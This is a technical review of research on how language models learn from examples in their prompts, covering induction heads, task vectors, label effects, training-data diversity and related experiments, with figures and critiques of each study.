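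Another reply cited the logit lens and the tuned lens, two methods for turning a middle layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. These predictions get better from layer to layer, which could mean that the model is refining a guess. Blaine answered that the later layers of any deep network contain more useful features, so a classifier trained on them will do better. A single lens that worked at every layer would be more convincing evidence. Lenses transfer between layers with only a small loss of accuracy, but the loss tends to grow with the distance between layers. Even a model that clearly refined its guess might not be using gradient descent, as the comparison with Newton's method showed for regression.

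### Gradient descent or nearest neighbours?

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared language models with two simple classifiers instead of with fine-tuned copies of the same models. One classifier was logistic regression, which they chose to represent gradient descent, and the other was a vote among the nearest neighbours. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B on six datasets. For each test item, the language models and the classifiers got the same set of up to 30 examples, chosen for their similarity to the item.

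On news topics, all five methods reached 88% or 89% accuracy with ten examples and mostly chose the same labels. On film-review sentiment, the classifiers reached 72% and 73%, while the language models reached 90% to 93%. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on sentiment with one example, so most of its accuracy probably came from its earlier training. The language models' labels matched the classifiers' more often when the examples were more relevant to the test item, and on average they matched nearest neighbours slightly more often than logistic regression. Narnoli and Surdeanu take this as evidence that attention works more like nearest neighbours than like gradient descent.

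The difference is too small to support a strong conclusion, especially as the two classifiers often gave the same answers. They also used text representations from a separate model rather than the language models' own activations. In addition, a single gradient step from zero weights each example's output by its input's similarity to the query, which is very close to a weighted vote among neighbours. A model that took one such step could therefore look more like nearest neighbours than like a fully fitted logistic regression.

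Narnoli and Surdeanu also describe a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues that supports the opposite conclusion. It found that rare examples influence language models more than common ones, as they do in people. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a sign of learning from errors, as in gradient descent, where a badly predicted example causes a larger update. But in Bayesian learning, too, an unexpected observation changes the posterior more than an expected one. The effect is therefore evidence that language models respond to surprise, as several of the candidate algorithms would.

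## What mechanisms for learning from examples have been found inside language models?

Researchers have also looked for the internal parts of language models that produce their answers, because comparing those answers with the answers of gradient descent or nearest neighbours can't establish how the model produces them. They have found two mechanisms that also appear in small transformers trained on Markov chains: induction heads, which copy what followed earlier occurrences of a token, and task vectors, which encode the task shown in the prompt.

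### Induction heads in language models

In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, in the broad sense of the term, in large language models. They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, during the same short period in which the models gained most of their in-context learning ability. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the gain occurred at that time too. Removing the heads from small models without feed-forward networks greatly reduced the ability.

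For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. Exact copying also can't explain how a model continues "chien →" with "dog" when "dog" isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some attention heads complete patterns when the current tokens are only similar to earlier ones.

Language models rely on induction heads for sequences of random tokens. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences from chunks such as a b c, b c a and c b a in random order. The token after c is a in the second chunk but b in the third, so copying what followed every earlier c isn't enough to predict the next token. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights learned to predict these sequences from context. Removing their induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance performance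 and made the largest much worse, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

Some induction heads in the later layers learned to copy only from earlier chunks of the right kind, much as heads in synthetic models match longer contexts in high-order Markov chains. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers removed a head that looks one position back. An induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but almost never to those in the right chunk. Since this matching requires a step that copies the previous token, the model presumably has other heads that do this.

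### Extracting a task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model condenses its examples into a single vector. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model should answer "Yellow". Their test had three steps:

1. Run the model on the same examples with an unrelated query, such as "Plum →".
2. Record the activation at the last arrow after one of the middle layers.
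3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, and replace the activation at the arrow in that layer with the recorded one.

The unrelated query keeps the answer for "Corn" out of the vector, and the second run has no examples for the later layers to use. On 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights kept about 80–90% of their full-prompt accuracy when given the vector instead of examples. With neither, they reached only 10–20%. For capital cities, LLaMA 13B scored 17% without examples, 84% with the vector and 86% with the full prompt. The vector sometimes worked much less well, as in Pythia 2.8B, where accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation was 76% with the full prompt and 26% with the vector.

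In another test, the examples stayed in the prompt but the vector came from a different task. When the examples showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for capitalizing letters, the model capitalized the letter 77% of the time. Gibson and colleagues got a similar result when they swapped task vectors between Markov chains. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that task vectors form in small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic data.

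Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the vector to particular attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many correct prompts for a task. Then they inserted the average while the model processed a prompt with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, they chose the ten heads with the largest effects, out of 448, and added up those heads' average outputs to get the task vector. They added this vector to the activation at the last position, about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks:

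| Model | Shuffled answers | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x', means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector for opposites and 55.2% with it.

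A task vector selects a task the model can already do. The vector for capital cities works for countries that don't appear in the examples, so the capitals must come from the model's weights. Gibson's small transformer handles memorized chains the same way.

Getting a model to perform a task by inserting a vector doesn't prove that the model normally uses that vector. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025), Yang, Cho and colleagues trained task vectors by gradient descent instead of extracting them from a prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vectors did better than extracted ones at every layer, and in early layers they matched or beat ordinary prompting. Later layers can therefore respond to vectors that no prompt produced. Extracted vectors are better evidence of what the model normally uses, because the model computed them from examples.

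### Which heads matter most?

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with the heads that produce task vectors in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They identified induction heads by measuring each head's attention on repeated sequences of random tokens, and task-vector heads by using the method of Todd and colleagues. They kept the top 2% of heads on each measure, and in seven of the models the two groups didn't overlap.

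They then removed chosen heads by replacing their outputs with average values, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In the smallest model, both groups mattered about equally. In larger models, removing task-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy, but much of this drop came from heads that belonged to both groups. When the researchers left the top task-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

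The results were reversed on Olsson's measure, which compares the 50th and 500th tokens. Removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million weights, though the difference was smaller in larger models. The two groups of researchers reached different conclusions partly because they measured different abilities.

The comparison favours task-vector heads because the researchers chose them for their effect on few-shot answers, but chose induction heads for their behaviour on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by choosing the heads on one set of tasks and testing them on another. But leaving the top task-vector heads in place also keeps the induction heads that help most with few-shot prompts. The result therefore shows that copying alone contributes little to these tasks, but heads that can copy may still be important.

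In versions of the Pythia models saved during training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and task-vector heads after about 16,000. Many task-vector heads started out as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy makes it easier to learn to produce task vectors, but they did not test this by suppressing induction heads during training.

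Gibson's transformers followed the same order when trained on a few hundred or a few thousand Markov chains. But they got worse at new chains after the switch, while the language models' few-shot accuracy kept rising. The language models were tested mostly on tasks they had already learned from text, such as naming capitals, so their accuracy could rise even if they weren't improving at unfamiliar tasks.

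### Recognizing a task or learning a new one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a model can use examples. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a task it already knows, then applies its existing knowledge. In task learning, it picks up a relation between inputs and labels that it did not learn in training. These correspond roughly to the memorizing and generalizing predictors in the synthetic experiments.

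In tests on GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, task recognition alone gave better-than-trivial accuracy, but it did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared as models grew, and it kept improving with more examples. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during training, as memorizing and generalizing do in models trained on synthetic data.

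In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in prompts with random ones and found that accuracy on classification and multiple-choice questions barely fell. It mattered more that the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. Random outputs would make a synthetic regression prompt useless, but the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest the task in a language prompt.

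In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the examples, so that good reviews were labelled "negative" and bad ones "positive". Small models still answered according to the labels' usual meanings, while large ones could follow the examples. Large models could also learn arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar".

These findings are compatible because random labels contradict one another, whereas reversed labels all support the same rule. Suppose a Bayesian predictor initially assigns a 99% probability to "positive" having its usual meaning, and assumes that one label in ten is wrong. After eight random labels, four right and four wrong, that probability is still 99%. After eight reversed labels, the reversed rule is more than 400,000 times as likely as the usual one. Small models that ignored reversed labels therefore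 either gave too little weight to the examples or relied on a far stronger prior.

The prior persists in larger models. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones. A classifier trained from scratch on the examples would do equally well with both, since reversing the labels only swaps the names of the classes.

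### Separate heads for recognition and learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two abilities in different attention heads. A transformer predicts a word by comparing its final activation with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary. The researchers classed a head as a recognition head if its output pointed strongly towards the vectors of the task's labels in general, and as a learning head if its output, within the space of those labels, pointed towards the right label and away from the wrong ones.

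In tests of Llama3-8B on seven text-classification datasets, with eight examples per prompt, nearly all of the model's answers were normally among the possible labels. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced that share to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of learning heads reduced it by only about 10%, but lowered accuracy by about 30%. The model still usually answered with a possible label, but was worse at choosing the correct one.

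The way the researchers chose the heads almost guarantees the first result, since removing outputs that point towards the labels should make the labels less likely. A test with arbitrary labels provides better evidence about learning. With ordinary labels such as "positive", the learning heads might have used the model's existing knowledge of sentiment. When the researchers replaced these with labels such as "1", the model could no longer rely on the labels' meanings, and removing the learning heads still reduced accuracy. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left nothing to learn from them, removing those heads had little effect.

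Yang, Cho and Inoue use "recognition" to mean only identifying the possible labels, which is narrower than Pan's definition. Induction heads overlapped much more with recognition heads than with learning heads, and removing the induction heads also caused large losses in performance. This seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt, but the tasks differ. A classification prompt already contains the possible answers, so copying helps, whereas a prompt asking for the capital of a new country usually doesn't contain the answer. Yang, Cho and Inoue also did not exempt task-vector heads when they removed the induction heads.

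### Labels that override what words mean

An attention head that promotes the labels in the prompt can also promote the wrong answer. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights on prompts containing eight labelled descriptions of animals, such as "barks, fetches sticks". When the labels were split evenly between "dog" and "cat", the models correctly labelled 51–86% of new dog descriptions. When all eight labels were "cat", accuracy was at most 12%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 86% with evenly split labels to 42% with seven "cat" labels and zero with eight.

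The score covers only dogs, so a model that always answers "cat" gets zero, even though "cat" is a reasonable answer after eight examples that all say "cat". Liu argues that a Bayesian account fails in a different test, in which the labels were a mixture of five words such as "foo", "bar" and "vex". Four models gave those five words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. But a Bayesian predictor should also give "dog" a low probability after eight labels, none of them an animal. When Wei and colleagues used "foo" and "bar" as labels, those words were the correct answers.

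The effect of order is harder to explain in this way, because order carries no information if the examples are independent. One correct "dog" example raised accuracy from zero to 100% when it came last but had no effect when it came first.

Liu also looked at what the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B would predict. For the dog descriptions, they favoured "dog" almost every time, and later layers switched to "cat". Liu concludes that the model finds the right answer and then overrides it. However, the test contains only dogs, so middle layers that favoured "dog" for every animal would get the same score. An intervention in Pythia-1B gives clearer evidence about where the error arises. Liu replaced the outputs of three attention layers with those from a prompt with balanced labels, which restored 98% of the lost probability of "dog".

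### Examples that displace a known formula

*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) used examples that did not conflict with the model's existing knowledge. Jang, Park and colleagues wrote 60 problems that require working out hidden quantities from data and then applying a textbook formula, such as finding when a cooling object will reach a given temperature. They tested GPT-5.2 with no examples and with ten, all generated by the same formula as the problem. The examples showed only inputs and answers, and GPT-5.2 wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4o then judged from the reasoning whether the answer came from the formula, from fitting a pattern to numbers, or from a mixture.

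| Field | Accuracy without examples | With ten | Formula-based answers without examples | With ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | 100.0% | 80.3% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | 91.8% | 81.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | 87.8% | 74.7% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | 85.7% | 65.7% |

When given examples, GPT-5.2 used the formula less often in every field. In one economics problem, it derived the correct answer of 1481.5 without examples. With examples, it started the derivation, then interpolated between two example answers and got 1544.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 also did worse in economics and better in geoscience with examples.

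"Suppress" is a strong word for this effect, since most answers still came from the formula. Switching methods also explains only part of the change in accuracy. In economics, the accuracy of formula-based answers fell too, from 88.3% to 78.2%. If it had stayed at 88.3%, overall accuracy would have been about 81%, so the switch accounts for roughly half the drop. In geoscience, the accuracy of formula-based answers rose from 54.1% to 71.6%. The model had often used the right law but got a convention wrong, such as whether to add or subtract a change in depth, and the examples could show which was right.

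Jang and colleagues also replaced the scientific terms with invented names, leaving the mathematics unchanged. Accuracy fell to between 2.5% and 14% without examples, and was between 22% and 40% with ten. The model had evidently recognized most of the problems from their vocabulary, and ten examples made up for only part of the lost accuracy.

### Knowledge, meaning and instructions

After one noiseless example of a linear function with 20 inputs, even the best predictor has 95% of its initial error. Language models, however, often need only one example. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1 70B to name things from descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite". It was right 74.6% of the time after one example and 88.0% after 24. The examples show that the answer should be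 a single word, but the model must already have learned what a moon is.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) tried to give a synthetic model knowledge of this kind in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer transformer on invented facts about 256 subjects, each with eight attributes, like a landmark's country or the year it was built. Filler tokens between the subject and the attribute indicated which attribute came next, as the wording of a sentence would. The model learned the facts, but when a prompt contained only pairs, like "Colosseum, Italy", its accuracy was close to zero, because only the examples indicated which attribute to recall.

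Further training on such pairs for half of the subjects taught the model to do this for the other half. As it learned, it formed task vectors that encoded the type of attribute. GPT-J and LLaMA can name capitals from bare pairs without this further training, presumably because their training text already contains many lists and tables. Vasudeva's model reproduces the division between stored facts and a vector that selects among them, but its facts are unrelated to one another, so it lacks associations like the one between "moon" and "night sky".

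The synthetic-function setup also has no instructions, which in language models affect how much weight the examples get. Wei and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions strengthened its ability to learn new labels, but strengthened its use of word meanings more. In Liu's experiments, putting the prompt into a chat format reduced the effect of identical labels in one instruction-trained Llama model, leaving a gap of 18 percentage points. Jang and colleagues tried telling the model which formula to use, and separately made it state the formula before it saw any examples. Neither instruction prevented the shift away from the formula in every field.

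## Do the findings on task diversity hold for models trained on natural data?

In the regression experiments, a researcher can create 32,768 tasks by drawing 32,768 weight vectors. Text isn't divided into tasks, so researchers can't directly check whether a text collection has enough tasks to pass a threshold like the one for regression.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* points out that even in synthetic work, some papers use "task diversity" for the number of tasks within one function class, and others for the number of function classes. For text, researchers often turn each passage into an embedding and measure how widely the embeddings spread. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 such measures, which can give substantially different scores to the same data. The most common one, the average distance between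 pairs of passages, did worse than several others at detecting when data had more categories, was spread more evenly across them, or had greater differences between them. Even a perfect measure of this kind would not count tasks, since a thousand news stories on different subjects may all train a model on the same few tasks.

Some researchers have therefore built artificial documents that resemble natural text but have a known number of hidden topics. *Beyond Scale* (2023), which proposes a "diversity coefficient" for text, describes a dataset of this kind.

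### Documents with a hidden topic

That dataset comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. For each document, they picked one of five hidden concepts, which set the transition probabilities of the hidden Markov model that generated the tokens. In real text, a concept might be the short biography, where a nationality tends to follow a name. To predict the next token well, a language model has to infer the document's concept. A model that can do this could also continue the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" with "Polish", because it can infer the concept from the examples. Such a model acts as the memorizing predictor, with concepts in place of weight vectors.

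Real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so such prompts are improbable under every concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the model can still identify the right concept if each example adds more evidence for it than the jumps take away. Suppose an example is ten times as probable under the right concept as under its closest rival, but the jump to the next example is a third as probable under the right concept as under the rival. Each example then multiplies the odds in favor of the right concept by about 3.3, and five examples multiply them by about 400.

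In experiments, accuracy rose with more examples and with longer ones. A four-layer transformer trained on only one concept got no benefit from examples, and it also failed on prompts from five concepts that were not in its training data. Five concepts are very few, so the diversity findings would predict this failure, and it is weak evidence about text with a vast number of topics. Transformers trained on short lists of Markov chains also failed on new chains, and began to handle them only when the list had dozens of entries. If text does work the same way as the five concepts, examples should help only with tasks that the training text already contains, but Xie and colleagues note that it is hard to test whether a large text collection contains a given task.

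*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) extends the same framework to tasks that are missing from the training data. These tasks have a prior probability of zero, which no number of examples can raise. A model can still complete such a task if someone breaks it into familiar steps, such as extracting a field from a record and then converting it, though errors can accumulate over the steps. Success on an apparently new task therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned anything new from its examples. But the framework assumes a finite list of known tasks, so it can't represent a model whose prior has spread beyond its training tasks, as happened in regression.

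### Rare items that appear in bursts

A rare surname may be absent from thousands of documents and then appear ten times in one. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues tested whether this burstiness encourages in-context learning. They used the character-classification task on which Singh and colleagues later trained models for much longer. They varied the share of bursty prompts, in which the query's character appeared three times among the examples. In the other prompts the characters were random, so the model could rarely copy the label from the examples and usually had to remember it from training.

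More bursty prompts led to more copying and less memorization, as did more characters, and copying required both bursts and a large number of characters. Going from 100 characters to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, improved copying even on characters held out of training. Adding characters makes each one rarer, but that doesn't fully explain the weaker memorization, because the model with 1,600 characters memorized much more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each. The effect of adding characters is the closest parallel in these experiments to the effect of task diversity.

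At first, models that were good at copying labels were bad at memorizing them. Models could do both when the characters' frequencies followed a pattern typical of words, in which the second most common item appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. With 12,800 characters, the ten most common account for about 29% of all appearances. The model memorized the labels of those ten and could still copy labels for new characters. Training on text should therefore produce both abilities, and it evidently does. But in the longer runs, models trained on moderately uneven frequencies slowly got worse at copying.

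The two artificial datasets seem to test different abilities. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence in order and carry forward a summary, never learned to copy labels in Chan's experiments. In Xie's experiments they beat transformers, reaching 96% accuracy on one version of the data, compared with 85% for the largest transformer. A running summary is enough to recognize a topic, but copying a label requires retrieving a specific earlier item.

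### Task-like patterns in real text

Ordinary text contains few lists of solved examples, but it often repeats a template. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, give the example of a passage that contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs automatically, they trained a language model for one step on the earlier phrase and checked whether it then predicted the later one better. The phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average.

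The researchers then replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models, with up to 1.6 billion weights, on the altered text. Accuracy on in-context tasks, such as changing a verb's tense, fell by 51% relative to models trained on the original text. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced accuracy by 2%. The larger drop remained when they left out simple repetitions of the same words.

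This is good evidence that repeated templates matter, although the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The random tokens appear exactly where earlier text would have helped, so they may teach the model to ignore its context as well as reduce its practice in using it. Chen and colleagues chose this method because the models already had the ability and needed to unlearn it. They suggest that the variety of templates explains why language models can handle so many tasks, and cite the regression threshold as support. But they removed all kinds of templates together, so they did not test whether variety matters separately from quantity.

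### When the abilities appear in training

Several developers have released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Wang and colleagues used these to follow task recognition and task learning in models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. Like Pan and colleagues, they measured recognition by giving the examples random labels, and learning by using arbitrary symbols as labels. They counted the two abilities as competing whenever one rose by more than a percentage point between checkpoints while the other fell by more than a point. In some models this happened more than half the time. Two independently fluctuating quantities would also move in opposite directions about half the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of competition. Larger models showed competition earlier but less intensely, which would make sense if extra capacity leaves room for both abilities.

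Small synthetic models improve abruptly, but language models appear to improve more smoothly. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) followed OLMo-7B, an open language model, on grammar and bitwise arithmetic tasks. The model's accuracy and the separation of tasks in its activations developed more gradually than in the synthetic models, probably because it was learning many tasks at once. Many sudden changes at different times would also look gradual when averaged.

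### Does generalization fade in language models?

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) found that the ability to infer an unfamiliar word's part of speech from its position does fade in models trained on natural text. In "the gluck is wug", for example, a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun from where it appears. The researchers used random embeddings in place of such words and tested whether a probe could recover the part of speech from the activations of MultiBERTs, models trained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia. The probe's accuracy rose early in training and fell to chance by the end. Accuracy declined similarly in Pythia-1.4B, which predicts the next token. Meanwhile, the MultiBERTs increasingly classified familiar words by the word itself rather than its position, even in scrambled sentences such as "The happy is dog".

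This resembles transient generalization, but the test is narrow. Late in training, a random vector is unlike any embedding the later layers have learned to process, so a model could fail on such vectors and still learn new tasks made of familiar words. The researchers also trained a new probe at each checkpoint on normal sentences, so as the model stored more about each word, the probe could rely on word identity and miss positional information that was still there.

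Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found repeated reversals instead of a single decline. They tested checkpoints of two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus. In one test, the prompt lists sums whose correct answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, then ends with a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. OLMo3-32B got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks stayed stable throughout. In a test with reversed labels, the models switched back and forth between following the examples and using the labels' usual meanings. Larger models followed the examples more often.

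In the arithmetic test, the examples fit both rules, so the model's choice between counting upwards and doing the sum depends only on its prior. If the prior is nearly balanced between the two, a small shift can change almost every answer, since all the prompts share the same pattern. The fall in accuracy to zero therefore doesn't mean that the model lost the ability to do arithmetic. Wen and colleagues also found jumps in the answers' probabilities, but these also change steeply when the rules are nearly balanced. Averaging the weights of five neighbouring checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

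The researchers propose that general and shallow strategies compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which one the model uses. As a preliminary test, they selected data from the original training run that had favoured one strategy or the other on the arithmetic prompts. Continued training on the selected data made the model use the intended strategy more consistently, while training on random data left it switching between the two. This supports their claim about recent data, but they did not vary the number of tasks.

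The swings may matter for safety training. After identical further training, a checkpoint that had done well on these tests resisted 53% of attacks in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, compared with 21% for a later checkpoint that had done badly.

### Copying an example or combining information

In most tests, copying from a similar example and working out the answer give the same result. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts where the two methods give different results. Each prompt defines four word endings, for instance "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations of size and number on invented words, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to complete the fourth, "big many wug". Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings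 of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Every prompt has new words and endings.

Of 17 language models, six strongly favoured the copied answer, eight strongly favoured the correct one, and three were in between. Size didn't determine the preference, as Pythia-12B favoured the copied answer and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B favoured the correct one.

The researchers also blocked attention to either the misleading ending or the requested word "many" to track which part of the prompt controlled the answer. In OLMo-2-7B, the requested word became more influential between 336 and 630 billion training tokens. The model's accuracy on a four-way choice rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could write the answer without being given choices at about 3.6 trillion. Eleven of 16 series of checkpoints never reached the accuracy criterion. Some of the others had temporary reversals,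 like those Wen and colleagues describe.

Yang and colleagues then continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, which normally copied, after replacing 3% of the text with synthetic documents that define endings and use them. After 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of them synthetic, the probability of copying had fallen from 82% to nearly zero. Natural passages that define a term and later use it had no such effect. In a smaller model, suppressing the attention heads that favoured copying didn't produce correct answers either.

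The new ability transferred little to other tasks. Five larger models trained on such documents improved on the endings but showed no reliable gain on other tests of combining information. A different set of exercises, rewritten from real documents, taught SmolLM2-1.7B to follow labels defined in the prompt. Its accuracy with made-up labels rose by 17.6 percentage points on one question-classification dataset, but the model still copied endings.

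This fits the distinction between the two meanings of task diversity. The synthetic documents contained many tasks from one family. Like models trained on synthetic functions, the language models learned to solve new tasks from that family but not from others. Researchers could use the same method to test the diversity threshold in a language model, by restricting the added documents to a fixed list of ending systems and measuring how long the list must be before the model can use systems that aren't on it.

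### Learning from examples in DNA

If the structure of the data matters more than whether it is language, models trained on other data should learn in context too. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* with Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next letter in DNA sequences. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every bit. They encoded the bits as randomly chosen DNA letters for Evo2 and as random digits for Qwen3 language models.

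In both families, each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. With a single example, Evo2 did far worse than guessing the most common output, so it is unlikely that it had already learned the rules in training. Evo2 was best at copying and local changes, while Qwen3 did better when the output depended on a single bit or on a summary of the whole string.

In-context learning therefore doesn't require human language. The result doesn't show which properties of DNA are responsible, though DNA does contain repeated motifs. DNA has only four letters, so none of them can be rare in the way a word can. If rare items matter here, they must be longer sequences.

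Breslow and colleagues assume that in-context learning in models trained on natural data is fundamentally different from in-context learning in models trained explicitly on example prompts, partly because models trained on example prompts generalize poorly outside the function classes they were trained on. But most of those models were trained on only one or two function classes, so narrow training could explain the difference even if both kinds of model use the same mechanism.

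### A precedent from architecture research

Predictions from small synthetic experiments have held at a larger scale in a different area, network design. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tested conclusions from synthetic tasks and models with under 100 million weights by training 64 language models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. One conclusion was that transformers benefit from "Canon layers", which add to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and those of the three tokens before it.

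At every size, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. At 8 billion weights, models with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The synthetic experiments had also suggested that gated linear attention, a simple alternative to attention, would match a more elaborate alternative once both had Canon layers, and it did. Earlier training runs on real text, with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, had been too small to reveal most of these differences.

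The predictions about reasoning remain untested at this scale. In the synthetic experiments, architectures differed in their ability to combine several facts. The larger models had to infer Bob's birth year from "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", with two other such pairs in the prompt. None reliably beat the one-in-three chance of guessing correctly, so the test can't be used to rank them. The transformers with 8 billion weights reached about 50% on the shortest prompts, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

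Allen-Zhu's experiments compare architectures trained on the same text. They show that small synthetic tasks can predict which of two architectures will learn better, but they don't test how many tasks a model needs in its training data before it can learn new ones.
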